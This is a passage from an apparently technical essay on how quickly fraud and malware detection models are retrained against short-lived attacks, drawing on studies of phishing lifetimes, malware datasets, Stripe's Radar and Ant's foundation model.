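Teams can also undo a retrain that made the model worse. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) tests a policy that can leave the model alone, retrain it, alert a person, or restore the earlier version. The policy retrains only if a detector has raised an alarm, 70% of the labels in the training window have arrived, and accuracy has fallen by at least five points. If there is an alarm but the other conditions fail, it alerts a person and keeps the current model.

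In its trial, each new version decides one case in five until 300 of those cases have labels, then every case until 600 more have labels. If it does noticeably worse than the old model at either stage, the policy rolls back. The researchers ran this policy and six others on 13 streams, with labels arriving 800 cases late. A policy earned a point for each correct prediction and lost points for each retrain, alert and rollback.

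When the score counted a retrain as no worse than one wrong prediction, one of the two simple policies, regular retraining or retraining on every ADWIN alarm, had the best score on every stream, though they only tied with doing nothing on one that had no drift. Switching off the trial, and with it the rollbacks, raised the cautious policy's score on 11 of the 13 streams and lowered it on one, because the trial was rejecting many new versions that would have helped. After a drift, the cautious policy also needs about 2,700 cases to collect labels, 2,300 for the first stage of the trial and 1,400 for the second. If the data change again within those 6,400 cases, the new version is out of date before it is fully in use.

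The rollback policy did worse than retraining on every alarm, even on a flight-delay stream designed to make rollback necessary. The stream's inputs were subtly corrupted so that retraining would teach the model the wrong lesson. The policy rolled back after the corruption started in 22 of 30 runs, but it still finished about 25,800 points behind, or nearly five percentage points of accuracy.

The cautious policy worked well when retrains were expensive. On four streams, it beat regular retraining, retraining on every alarm and never retraining over a range of retraining costs. These ranges began where one retrain cost as much as 41, 146, 162 and 237 wrong predictions, and all extended past 900. In the bank example, a $20,000 retrain costs as much as 400 mistakes at $50 each, which falls within all four ranges. On the streams with artificially added drift, the cautious policy also retrained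 before the drift only an eighth to a third as often as the ADWIN policy. On a stream of poker hands with no drift, regular retraining led to 379 useless retrains and the cautious policy to none.

The scoring probably undervalues rollback for a fraud team because it weights every mistake equally. A release that blocks most of a shop's customers for an hour does far more damage than the same number of errors spread over a month. Sadeghian and colleagues accept that the ranking could change if some errors counted more than others. In their tests, though, adding the trial to the ADWIN policy reduced the worst temporary fall in accuracy on only six of the 13 streams.

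### How fast companies release

Stripe moved gradually toward a faster retraining cycle. At first, an engineer logged in to a server and started each training run by hand. The service that replaced this process, described in Stripe's *Railyard*, lets other software start training as one step in a longer sequence of data jobs. Stripe began training its fraud models nightly with Radar 2.0, launched on 18 April 2018, according to SiliconANGLE's *Stripe launches new machine learning-based fraud prevention tool* (2018).

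By 2022, the model's design was limiting how quickly Stripe could retrain it. The model combined a neural network with XGBoost, which Stripe's engineers found hard to spread across many processors. Removing XGBoost alone would have reduced recall by 1.5%, so they redesigned the network with several parallel branches to make up the loss. The change cut training time by 85%, to under two hours, which implies that a run used to take around half a day. A run that long fits into a nightly cycle but leaves little time to repeat it if it fails.

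Stripe says the time it saved let engineers run several experiments in a working day and train on more data. Training on ten times as many payments still improved the model noticeably, and the team was working on a hundred times as many. But training time grows in proportion to the data, so on the same machines a tenfold increase would raise it from two hours back to twenty. A faster pipeline can be used either to retrain more often or to train on more data, and the bank-transfer results suggest that more data is often more useful for detecting fraud.

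Cursor, which makes a code editor, releases much faster. Its Tab model suggests the programmer's next edit, and the programmer accepts a suggestion by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explained in 2025 how the company trains on these choices. In a simplified version of their scheme, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

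0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Training therefore teaches the model to make a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Each update needs data on whether users accepted the current version's suggestions, so the team has to release each version before it can train the next. Releasing a version and collecting the data took 1.5 to 2 hours, at over 400 million requests a day. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Together, these changes left the number of accepted suggestions almost the same, so the gain was mostly fewer interruptions.

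This works because the labels arrive almost instantly. In RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, an open imitation of Cursor's system counts a suggestion as rejected if the user hasn't pressed Tab within ten seconds. A bank that counted every payment as genuine after ten seconds would mislabel nearly all its fraud. Programmers, unlike fraudsters, also have no reason to mislead the model.

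Cursor's model is frozen between releases, like the bank's, but only for hours at a time. Its coding agent, Composer, carries out longer tasks and is updated less often. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) reported that a new version could go out about every five hours, including the time to run the company's test suites to check for serious regressions. Users typically reacted to Composer's edits within an hour. The team expects feedback to slow as agents take on longer background jobs and users come back only every few hours, which would bring back some of the label delay Cursor has so far avoided.

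## When do attackers move faster than retraining?

Unlike the programmers who use Cursor, a fraud gang may have moved on by the time a new model is ready. Whether retraining works against them depends on how long the pipeline takes compared with how long the attack lasts.

The pipeline's time is the update lag, L. For a new fraud trick, it is the sum of five waits:

L = time to label + time to notice + time to train + time to test + time to release

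Suppose a bank needs five days to collect enough labels on the charity trick, a day to notice that its model is missing it, half a day to train a new version, a day to test it and half a day to release it. L is then eight days. If the bank cut its training time from twelve hours to two, roughly as Stripe did, L would fall by only about 5%. A bank that retrains every night can skip the day spent noticing the problem, but it still has to collect the labels.

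Let D be the number of days the attack lasts. If the attack does the same amount of harm every day, the share of the harm that comes before the fix is

min(1, L/D)

where min means the smaller of the two numbers, so the share never exceeds 100%. With an eight-day lag, a malware family that circulates for 90 days does 9% of its harm before the fix. A fraud ring that works for ten days does 80%. A phishing site, which imitates a real company's website to steal passwords, does all of its harm if it is online for a single day.

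Halving the lag to four days would halve the first two shares, but the phishing site's share would stay at 100%. A faster pipeline doesn't help against an attack that short until its lag drops below a day.

### How long attacks last

Oest, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Sunrise to Sunset*, measured how long phishing attacks last. Many phishing pages load logos and scripts from the servers of the company they imitate, so the company can record who visits them. Working with a large financial company, the researchers logged about 4.8 million visits by its customers in one year. The average attack ran for 21 hours from first victim to last. Anti-phishing organizations detected it about nine hours after the first victim, and browser warnings took about seven more hours to reach their full effect.

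These figures also show that phishing does more of its harm early in an attack, whereas L/D assumes that harm is spread evenly. Detection came about 41% of the way through the average attack, but 63% of the victims had already visited the page by then. L/D therefore understates the harm that phishing does before a slow fix arrives. It would be more exact to use F(L), the share of the total harm that an attack has done by time L, but a team would have to estimate F from past attacks.

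At least 7.4% of the customers who visited a phishing page later had a fraudulent transaction, on average 5.2 days after the visit. About 96% of these transactions came within 14 days. This leaves days to update a payment model, compared with only hours for a phishing filter, but an eight-day lag would still be too slow for the average theft.

Attacks look longer when researchers measure them by web domain. Oest and colleagues grouped the pages on each domain into a campaign, and the average campaign lasted 13.55 days. The largest lasted 259 days. They list the dates and customer visits for the 20 largest campaigns, so the formula can be applied to real attacks. If visits were spread evenly within each campaign, 52% would have come within the first eight days and 15% within the first day. Nine of the 20 campaigns ended within six days, so retraining with an eight-day lag would have come too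 late for all nine.

Individual phishing sites often disappear even faster. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *7 Days Later*, checked 286,237 reported phishing addresses every 30 minutes. Half were offline within 5.46 hours, but the mean lifetime was 54 hours because some sites lasted for weeks. In a test described in *INFERMAL* (2025), researchers reported 768 phishing domains to the registrars that had sold them. Those domains stayed up for 70 minutes on average, compared with 61 minutes for similar domains they didn't report.

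Other scams last much longer. *An Overview of 7726 User Reports* (2025), a study of scam text messages, found a median lifetime of 118 days for the web domains in them, though it cites an earlier study with a median of about half an hour. Scammers renew and reuse domain names, so a domain can outlast many separate scams. In *Tracking What Works* (2026), the median campaign spreading infostealers, malware that steals passwords and other data, lasted 22 days from first to last observed infection. The researchers watched for only 47 days, so the true median may be higher.

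| What the researchers timed | Lifetime | Share of harm within an eight-day lag |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing domain (*INFERMAL*) | about 1 hour (mean) | 100% |
| Phishing address after detection (Lee and colleagues) | 5.46 hours (median) | 100% |
| Phishing attack, first to last victim (Oest and colleagues) | 21 hours (mean) | 100% |
| Phishing campaign on one domain (Oest and colleagues) | 13.55 days (mean) | 59% |
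| Infostealer campaign (*Tracking What Works*) | 22 days (median) | 36% |
| Domain in scam texts (*An Overview of 7726 User Reports*) | 118 days (median) | 7% |

The lifetime that matters depends on what the defense has to relearn when attackers move on. A blocklist has to add every address separately, so the lifetime of each address matters. Google Safe Browsing, the list behind the warnings in Chrome, Safari and Firefox, caught only 18.4% of the addresses that Lee and colleagues followed, and took 4.5 days on average to do so. By their count, 84% of phishing sites were offline before the list detected them.

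A trained model relies on features that many pages or emails share, so the D that matters is how long the pattern lasts. *Machine Learning (In) Security* (Ceschin, Gomes and colleagues, 2020) cites a finding that 68% of the phishing emails Gmail blocks differ from one day to the next. Gmail blocked all of these emails, so its defenses can evidently stop an email they haven't processed before. The figure doesn't include the phishing emails that got through.

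### Malware detectors tested in time order

Malware gives the best evidence on retraining because researchers have large collections of dated files. For years, most researchers split these files into training and test sets at random, so detectors trained partly on files newer than some of those they were tested on. Malware also comes in families of similar files, so a detector trained on one member of a family can easily catch the others.

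Some researchers had already asked for tests in time order. In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) turned the idea into rules and measured how much breaking them inflates the results. The rules require that every training file be older than every test file, that the harmless and malicious files come from the same period, and that the share of malware in the test be realistic, which the researchers set at 10% for Android apps.

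They applied the rules to two well-known detectors, using 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016. DREBIN looks for features in an app's code and settings, and MaMaDroid models the calls between functions. The table shows F1, which combines precision and recall, with 10% malware in both the training and test data.

| How the researchers chose the files | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| Training and test files drawn at random | 0.91 | 0.83 |
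| Training files newer than test files | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Harmless and malicious files from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Trained on 2014, tested on 2015 and 2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

The third row is misleading because a detector can learn to recognize when an app was made instead of whether it is malware. If all the harmless apps are newer, for example, calling a recently introduced Android function is a good sign that an app is harmless, but only in that dataset.

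The mix of malware and harmless files matters as much as their order. When 90% of the training and test files were malware, the two detectors scored 0.94 and 0.96 even with the files in time order. Real app stores contain mostly harmless apps, so a buyer who relied on these scores would expect far too much of the detectors.

The last row is also a test of a frozen model, since neither detector was updated during the two test years. Part of the fall from 0.91 to 0.58 comes from removing the unfair advantage of random selection and part from the detector going out of date, but the comparison can't show how much each contributes.

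### Late labels and scarce analysts

Putting the files in chronological order isn't enough, because their labels also change over time. Researchers often take labels from VirusTotal, a website that runs dozens of antivirus scanners on every file it receives. Scanners often miss a new malicious file and flag it only later. A researcher who uses today's labels for old files therefore gives the detector information that nobody had at the time.

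In *Reviewer Integration and Performance Measurement for Malware Detection* (2015), Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues measured the effect of delayed labels on 1.1 million files that users had sent to VirusTotal between January 2012 and June 2014. Among files that VirusTotal scanned more than once, 29.6% gained at least five detections between the first scan and the last, and only 0.25% lost that many. The researchers retrained a logistic regression every week and tested it on the following week's files. When they trained it on the final labels, it caught 91% of the malware while wrongly flagging 0.5% of the harmless files, but when they trained it only on labels available at the time, it caught 72%.

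They also simulated several label delays. The table gives the share of malware caught with a false-positive rate of 1%.

| When the detector's training data gets the correct label | Malware caught |
|---|---|
| Whenever somebody happened to rescan the file | 76% |
| Four weeks after the file appears | 80% |
| One week after the file appears | 84% |
| Immediately (impossible in practice) | 92% |

A one-week delay lowers performance by eight percentage points. The true loss is probably larger, because some malware stays undetected for longer than the simulated delays. Miller and colleagues cite a 2015 industry report in which defenders had detected 66% of malware within a day, 72% within a week and 93% within a month. Ceschin and colleagues cite research showing that antivirus labels may take 20 or 30 days to settle after a new threat appears. If a team waits 30 days for its labels, a malware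 family that lasts 90 days does at least a third of its harm before the fix, instead of 9%.

Human analysts can shorten the wait. Miller and colleagues gave their system a daily budget of expert reviews, and simulated each review by revealing the file's final label. Ten reviews a day raised the detection rate from 72% to 77%, with false positives still at 0.5%. Eighty a day raised it to 89%, close to the 91% that the detector reached with final labels for every file. When the simulated experts missed 10% of the malware and wrongly flagged 5% of the harmless files, the detection rate was still 82%.

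The pipeline labels a file as harmless if the scanners pass it, the current model doesn't confidently flag it and no expert reviews it. A review therefore changes a training label only if the expert finds malware, so the system sends experts the most suspicious of these files. A more common method, which requests labels for the files the model is least sure about, caught 17 percentage points less malware at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

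The experts reviewed 80 of the roughly 1,200 new files in the dataset each day, or one in 15. McAfee, an antivirus company, was receiving over 300,000 files a day at the time, and reviewing the same share would have meant 20,000 reviews a day. Miller and colleagues suggest training on a sample instead. Their own sample, about 1% of VirusTotal's files, was enough to beat the commercial scanners. But a 1% sample would probably contain few or no files from a small new attack.

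Detection improved as the retraining interval got shorter, but the gains began to fade at about two weeks. The data are more than ten years old, so the exact interval may have changed. The diminishing gains still fit the pattern in fraud, where the wait for labels limits how much a team gains from retraining more often.

### Frozen and retrained detectors compared

Minnei, Manca and colleagues (2026), in *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time*, compared a frozen detector with updated ones. They tested monthly updates on 1.5 million Windows files from 2017 and 2018, and quarterly updates on Android apps from 2020 to mid-2022. The table shows the average share of malware that a random forest caught at a false-positive rate of 1%.

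| How the detector learned from new files | Windows | Android |
|---|---|---|
| Never retrained | 56.6% | 71.9% |
| Labels for all new files | 86.7% | 83.1% |
| Labels for 10% of new files, best selection method | 85.5% | 80.6% |
| Labels for 10% of new files, chosen at random | 79.0% | 76.0% |
| Labels for 1% of new files, best selection method | 69.0% | 75.2% |
| The detector's own guesses as labels, best version | 52.3% | 71.8% |

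Retraining recovered 30 percentage points on Windows, and labelling a well-chosen tenth of the files worked almost as well as labelling all of them. A detector retrained with its own confident guesses as labels did worse than the frozen one on Windows and no better on Android.

A tenth of the Windows files is still about 200 a day, more than twice the largest review budget that Miller and colleagues report. One percent is about 20 a day, but recovered only 12 of the 30 points. Part of the frozen detector's decline may also be artificial, because the 2017 and 2018 files come from two releases that selected files differently.

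The researchers tested each month's detector on new files before adding those files to the training data, so the next update came about two weeks, on average, after a new kind of malware appeared. The labels were then available immediately and always correct. Monthly retraining could help this much only if most Windows malware resembled malware from earlier months. If attackers had changed their methods every week, each new version of the detector would have been out of date on release.

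Retraining on an alarm also works in some malware tests. In *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026) sorted 23,190 Android malware samples by date, divided them into batches of 50, and tested models that classified malware by family. A neural network trained only on the first batch got 82.5% of cases right, and one retrained on every batch got 96.7%. Retraining only after a drift detector raised an alarm gave 94.9% accuracy with about 65% fewer retrains. In Dasari's simulations, by contrast, regular schedules clearly beat alarms under abrupt and gradual drift.

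These results are too favorable to retraining, mainly because each new version trained on 30 samples from a batch and was tested on the other 20, so the lag was almost zero. The frozen model also started with only 30 samples from each of the two families. The researchers had too few samples for a separate tuning set, so they tuned the models on the test data, and they describe the results as an upper bound. Some of the dates are also wrong, since the earliest is in 2005, before the first Android phone went on sale.

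Laboratory results can also overstate how much malware a new model will catch in use. *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem* (Kaya, Chen et al., 2024) studied detectors that watch what a program does while it runs. In a sandbox, an isolated computer for running suspicious programs, such detectors catch about 95% of malware at a false-positive rate of 1%. On real users' computers, they caught about 17% when trained on sandbox recordings and about 49% when trained on recordings from real computers.

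One reason is that antivirus products run simpler checks first, so the detector receives only the programs those checks couldn't classify. Another is that programs behave differently on different computers, and some malware does nothing when it detects a sandbox. The best improvements Kaya and colleagues tried raised the two figures to 22% and 52%. Retraining more often on sandbox recordings wouldn't close this gap, because they are the wrong kind of data.

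The exposure formula assumes that the new version stops the attack completely. If it catches only a share r of what remains, and L is shorter than D, the share of harm that gets through is

1 − r(1 − L/D)

For a malware family that lasts 90 days and a lag of eight days, the share is 21% at r = 0.87 and 55% at r = 0.49. At r = 0.49, halving the lag to four days lowers the share only to 53%. These values of r are averages over all malware, and a new family could be easier or harder to catch. But against a long attack, a team with a weak detector should improve it before speeding up the pipeline.

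### Faster and cheaper, but not new

In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre found that attacks using AI agents were faster, cheaper and more persistent than earlier attacks, but not novel, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. The distinction between faster attacks and novel ones matters because a retrained model copes differently with speed, volume and novelty.

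A model that scores one file at a time gives a malicious file the same score whether its author spent a month or a minute writing it. If AI only helps attackers use familiar methods faster, the model will catch the same share of their attempts and have nothing new to learn. But it may miss a new method until the next version arrives.

Suppose a detector faces 1,000 attempts a week and catches 95% of those that use familiar methods, so 50 get through. If cheap tools triple the number of attempts, 150 get through. If the number stays at 1,000 but 100 of them use a method that the detector misses completely, 145 get through. The harm is almost the same, but retraining helps only in the second case, where the weekly total falls back toward 50 after the lag. In the first case, the total stays at 150 until developers build a detector that catches more of the familiar attacks.

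More attempts also reduce the share of files that experts can label. If the number of files in the study by Miller and colleagues tripled and the experts still reviewed 80 a day, they would check one file in 45 instead of one in 15.

Attackers can get past a detector by trying repeatedly, even without new methods. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, an attacker has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries and a 63% chance in 100. The real figure is usually lower, because a fixed model gives near-copies similar scores, so if it catches one it tends to catch the others. But the model also stays the same until the next release, so the attacker can use what they learn from each failure.

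Developers can make attackers' easy variations less useful by choosing the model's inputs to ignore small differences. Miller and colleagues replaced each character in some text fields with a symbol for its type, so that the random-looking names 3PUe5f and 7SEi2d became identical. They also grouped numbers into wide ranges. An attacker who generates a thousand random names or writes a few more files to the disk therefore barely changes the model's inputs.

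A fixed model can also catch some malware that other detectors miss. In the same study, 6,873 malicious files got past every scanner on VirusTotal when they first appeared. With 80 reviews a day, the detector caught 42% of them at a false-positive rate of 0.5%. Many of these files probably resembled older malware in ways the detector could use.

Speed does matter once attackers find something that works. Suppose a gang uses a trick until the bank's fix arrives, then spends S days finding another one. The bank is exposed for L days out of every L + S, so the exposed share of the time is

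L / (L + S)

If attackers need 30 days to find a new trick and the bank's retraining lag is eight days, they have a working trick 21% of the time. If AI cuts the search to two days, that rises to 80%, and the bank would have to cut its lag to about half a day to get back to 21%. The trick can be one that has been used before, as long as the current model misses it.

Attackers could vary their work quickly before AI agents were common. Lee and colleagues describe an Instagram phishing campaign that changed its redirect addresses nine times in 24 hours. They also found that sites whose appearance changed more than 100 times had a median lifetime of 17 days, compared with 1.93 hours for sites that changed very little. They take this as evidence that changing a site's appearance prolongs its life. But their crawler visited only every 30 minutes, so a site had to survive for at least 50 hours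 to show 100 changes. Some of the correlation must therefore exist because longer-lived sites had more time to show changes.

Automation can shorten the defenders' lag as well. *PhishLumos* (2025) presents a system that starts from one phishing address and looks for the rest of the campaign, and takes about a minute per address. It identified campaigns a median of 192.8 hours (about eight days) before a human analyst confirmed them. If a team could use these findings as training labels, the team would avoid most of the wait for confirmation.

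The system also found 77,391 addresses missing from the researchers' original list. Of these, 80.5% were later flagged by at least one of 90 security engines. That is a weak standard, since Miller and colleagues required four scanners to agree before calling a file malicious. The researchers think the rest are well-hidden phishing sites, but some may be ordinary websites, which a filter retrained on the system's labels would learn to block.

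## What can react before the next retrain, and does the model stay fixed?

A bank with an eight-day update lag still has to handle the first day of an attack. It can use tools that leave the deployed model unchanged, such as rules and extra checks, or a model that responds by itself, through its inputs or weights.

Card testing, which the gang did with charity donations, needs a faster response than a nightly retrain. Software lets thieves try thousands or even millions of stolen cards on one site, and the shop pays a fee on every attempt, so a small shop can go bankrupt within hours. During a wave of these attacks between February and August 2022, Stripe blocked more than 20 million attempts a day at the peak.

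### Rules and block lists

An analyst can write a simple rule that the system applies to every payment. A guide from Stripe gives the example of a shop where declined payments from one brand of card are rising, mostly for gift cards. The guide's sample rule blocks a payment over $20 if it is made with a prepaid card of that brand by a buyer who has no account and has made more than two charges in the past hour. A block list is simpler still, since it only names the cards, addresses or devices to refuse.

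A rule can take effect within minutes because it needs no training. But someone has to notice the pattern first, and a careful team then backtests the rule on past payments to see what it would have blocked. Suppose 200 fraudulent donations arrive alongside 800 honest ones that look the same. If a rule refuses them all, four out of five refusals are wrong. If the analyst limits the rule to cards with another small payment in the same hour, it might stop 150 of the frauds and only 40 honest donations, so about one refusal in five is wrong. The gang can then get around the rule by waiting an hour between payments.

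Rate limiters cap how many requests a system accepts in a short period. They don't depend on what fraud looks like, so they work on attacks nobody has analyzed. Stripe added dozens of them in 2022, and they blocked nearly 40 million card tests that year. But a popular sale can also reach the cap.

Rules leave the model unchanged, and people do all the adapting. But they go stale without anyone noticing. A refused payment never gets a label, so a rule can keep turning away honest customers after the gang has left. Stripe advises businesses to keep few enough rules that they can monitor each one.

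### Extra checks, holds and human review

A bank that doubts a payment can ask for more evidence instead of refusing it. It might show the buyer a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to stop automated programs, or use 3D Secure (3DS), in which the cardholder's bank can ask the buyer to confirm the payment. These checks take effect at once, and checking an honest customer by mistake does less harm than refusing the payment because the customer can still pass.

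Stripe's *Optimizing payments at scale* describes choosing between these responses by estimating each one's chance of a completed sale, chance of fraud and cost, then picking the one with the highest expected profit. Suppose a sale earns a shop $30 if it is genuine and loses $120 if it is fraudulent, and the estimated risk of fraud is 10%. Accepting the payment has an expected profit of 0.9 × $30 − 0.1 × $120 = $15, and refusing it has none. If a 3DS check stops nearly all fraud but makes 15% of honest customers give up, the expected profit is 0.9 × 0.85 × $30, or about $23. If half of them give up, it falls to $13.50, and the shop should accept the payment without a check. Stripe finds that 3DS completion is low at many US card issuers.

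According to that guide, Stripe's fraud tools reduce fraud by 38% on average and block fewer than 0.05% of legitimate payments. An earlier account by a Stripe engineer put the share of legitimate payments blocked at 0.1%. Both block rates probably exclude customers who abandon a check.

The part of the system that picks the response is an optimizer in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, because it compares options by an explicit objective. Engineers wrote both the objective and the list of options, so its goal is known. Stripe treats the choice as a contextual bandit problem. Systems built this way usually keep learning from the results of their choices, so this part may adapt in use even while the fraud model stays fixed.

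Companies can also act after accepting a payment. Stripe watches for new evidence for hours afterwards and can reverse the charge if the same card turns up in a confirmed attack elsewhere. Speed matters because refunding a US debit payment after it settles can cost 24 times as much as reversing it before then. A shop can hold a parcel in the meantime, but it can't take back a gift card code that the thief has already spent. A reversal also does little against card testing, since the thief has already learned that the card works.

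Human review is the slowest of these responses. Like the others, it happens only if something flags the payment, so a gang whose donations get low scores avoids review unless a rule requires it.

### A frozen model with live inputs

A frozen model can react to an attack by itself if its inputs include running counts, such as how many different cards have been used from one internet address in the past hour. The system updates the count after each payment, but the model's response to each count was set in training.

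Suppose a simple fraud model learned last month that many cards from one address are a bad sign. For a small payment with nothing else unusual, its formula is

log-odds of fraud = −7 + 0.8 × (cards from this address in the past hour)

The bank blocks payments with a risk above 50%. A gang writes a new program to test 1,000 stolen cards on a charity's website, all from one address.

| Cards from the address so far | Log-odds | Risk of fraud | Decision |
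|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6.2 | 0.2% | Accept |
| 5 | −3.0 | 4.7% | Accept |
| 8 | −0.6 | 35% | Accept |
| 9 | 0.2 | 55% | Block |

The model accepts the first eight tests and blocks the other 992. Neither the program nor the charity appeared in the model's training data, and its weights never changed.

This only works if the count is up to date. If the gang tests ten cards a second and the system updates the count once a minute, about 600 tests can get through before the count changes. This delay replaces the update lag, but engineers can often cut it to a fraction of a second.

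Counts also cause false alarms. Students in a university dormitory may share one internet address, and the model would block the ninth one to donate to a popular appeal. More inputs help reduce these errors. If earlier purchases at the same charity with the ninth student's card lower the log-odds by 3, the estimated risk falls from 55% to about 6%. The Stripe engineer likewise writes that the number of cards per address can be high for legitimate reasons and has to be weighed with the other inputs.

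The gang can respond by using 200 addresses and testing five cards from each. No address's count then exceeds five, and the model accepts every test. A second count, of small payments to the same charity in the past ten minutes, would catch this, but only if engineers had already built it and training had given it enough weight. Live inputs therefore help a model catch new versions of a type of attack it was trained on. Stripe's engineers once added a flag for whether a business was under a distributed attack, and it helped less than they expected because the model had already learned the pattern from other inputs.

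Reputation scores work in much the same way, except that they record information about an address or device. Bakouch explains in *Expanding Stripe Radar to protect more of your business* that when Stripe blocks a stolen card at one shop, it flags the address and device for payments across its whole network, including bank debits and digital wallets. A mistaken flag also applies across the whole network.

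A deployed model that takes counts and reputation scores as inputs is still a fixed heuristic. Only the inputs change, and engineers can read and correct them.

### Pretrained models that recognize unfamiliar attacks

Some payment companies now train one large model on billions of past payments before tuning it to detect fraud. This foundation model learns what ordinary spending looks like, so it might flag an attack that doesn't match any known fraud pattern.

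Stripe announced a payments foundation model in 2025, trained on tens of billions of payments. *Stripe's Payments Foundation Model*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with Stripe's Emily Sands, reports that the model's first result was to raise the detection rate for card testing from 59% to 97%. Stripe's announcement gives the gain as 64% for attacks on large businesses, "practically overnight", which matches, since 97 is 64% more than 59. The share of attacks that got through fell from 41% to 3%, a factor of almost 14. Stripe's earlier models had taken two years to cut card testing by 80%.

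These figures are limited evidence about new attacks because they don't separate unfamiliar attacks from familiar ones and don't include a false-alarm rate. The jump also came from replacing one model with a better one, which is an ordinary release.

*Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model tested at Ant International, a payment company. The model has about 7 billion weights, of which about 1.7 billion are active for any one task. One part reads the histories of the buyer, the card and the device. In pretraining, it learns to match the early part of a history with a summary of what happened next, which requires no fraud labels. Engineers then tune the model on labelled payments.

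From June to October 2026, Ant randomly divided payments among this model and two others, including an XGBoost model that it refits periodically. At first, when the models only scored payments, the new model ranked 29.79% of the frauds among its riskiest 0.5% of payments, compared with 7.39% for XGBoost. Once the models began making decisions, disputed payments were about 28% lower with the new model. Across the whole test and all its businesses, losses were 37.88% lower.

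The new model caught more fraud than XGBoost with both limited to intervening in 0.5% of payments, but false alarms remain common. If one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, a million payments contain 1,000 frauds and the limit allows 5,000 interventions. The new model would catch about 298 of the frauds and XGBoost about 74, and each would also stop or delay more than 4,700 honest payments.

The trial is strong evidence that the new model is better than a regularly refitted one. But the new model is also much larger and has richer inputs, so we can't tell from the trial how much of the gain comes from recognizing new attacks. Visa's researchers report similar gains from models of this kind. *TREASURE* (Yeh and Saini, 2025) improved the detection of abnormal behavior by 111% over production systems, and *TransactionGPT* (2025) describes a model that beat a production system at spotting anomalous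 payments.

Pretraining also reduces the number of labels a team needs. On Ant's Hong Kong payments, the training data contained only 732 frauds. A pretrained model tuned on a tenth of the labels caught 27.75% of fraud within the 0.5% budget, while the same design trained from scratch on all the labels caught 10.41%. A bank might therefore be able to retrain against a new trick after a few dozen confirmed cases. But a tenth of all the old labels includes many kinds of fraud, whereas the first labels for a new trick cover only the cases the bank happened to discover early.

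A foundation model can react to the first payment in an attack if that payment looks unusual enough. Ant's model takes about 47 milliseconds on average to compute a score, and the whole decision has to be made within 250 milliseconds. Its weights stay fixed between releases. Unlike a decision tree, a network this large is big enough to contain an internal search, but it only has to turn one payment and its history into a score.

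### Updating the weights in use

Incremental updates change the deployed model itself. It can respond within moments of a label, but no sooner than the label arrives.

In *Evaluating the Efficacy of Instance Incremental vs. Batch Learning*, the 2024 study of bank transfers, the best incremental model scored lower than XGBoost retrained monthly. The table shows average scores over eight months, on a scale where a perfect ranking of accounts scores 100 and a random one about 0.1.

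| Model | How it learned during the test | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | Retrained monthly on the latest three months | 23.4 |
| XGBoost | Never updated | 19.9 |
| XGBoost | Retrained monthly on the latest month | 19.2 |
| Adaptive random forest | Updated after every label | 14.2 |
| Hoeffding tree | Updated after every label | 8.8 |
| Hoeffding tree with ADWIN | Updated after every label, dropping branches on an alarm | 2.0 |

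Even the frozen XGBoost model beat the best incremental one on average. Surprisingly, adding a drift detector made the tree much worse (last row). The study suggests that error rates mostly reflect genuine accounts when fraud is this rare, so the detector may have removed the branches that recognized returning kinds of fraud. In a separate test on artificial data with average label delays of up to 70,000 cases, the best batch model usually matched or beat the best incremental one, however long the delay.

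Later tests support this result and help explain it. In *Robust Stream Classification using Time Neutralising Decision Trees*, Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026) let an incremental tree that resets itself on a DDM alarm learn only once every 50 cases instead of after each one. Its kappa, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for chance, fell from 0.61 to 0.45 on electricity prices, from 0.42 to 0.07 on forest types and from 0.63 to 0.19 on a set of outdoor objects. These scores don't include a correction for a bug in the software library, and none of the streams is about fraud. But the falls are large for a wait of at most 50 cases, and a busy bank handles far more cases than that before its first label arrives.

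Their alternative rebuilds a tree from stored data and uses each case's arrival time during training. It drops old cases only where they conflict with recent ones. For the charity trick, it could drop last year's innocent donations and keep everything the bank knows about laptops. If an old pattern returns, the next rebuild can use the old cases again. This tree ranked first among the single-tree methods on 24 streams, but it can miss a change if the labels in a region swap places while their overall mix stays the same.

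Awad and Sengar (2026), in *When Does Oversampling Help?*, tested 15 incremental models on six artificial streams and six real ones, including card fraud. On the artificial streams, predictions made when a case arrived got worse the longer the labels were delayed. Most of this loss disappeared if the model scored each case again just before its label arrived, because it had learned from other labels in the meantime. As with the rescoring that Nguyen and colleagues tested, the better score comes too late for the checkout decision. Some methods also generated artificial examples of the rare class, but on the real streams this added a detectable benefit beyond rescoring in only one configuration.

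Dasari's result in favor of updating after every case therefore probably doesn't carry over to fraud teams, whose labels arrive late. With late labels, an incremental model often performs worse than a retrained one, and it also doesn't stay fixed. A logistic regression that updates itself still can't contain a search, but nobody has tested the version that is making decisions.

A faster pipeline can provide much of the expected benefit of incremental updating without changing the model in use. During the 2022 wave of card testing, Stripe improved the flow of data into Radar so that it could launch an upgraded model within an hour, down from a day or two. Fast labelling mattered as much as fast releases, and Stripe had to develop its own method because card networks supply no labels for card testing. Over that year, Stripe halved the number of successful card-testing attacks without blocking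 a larger share of honest payments.

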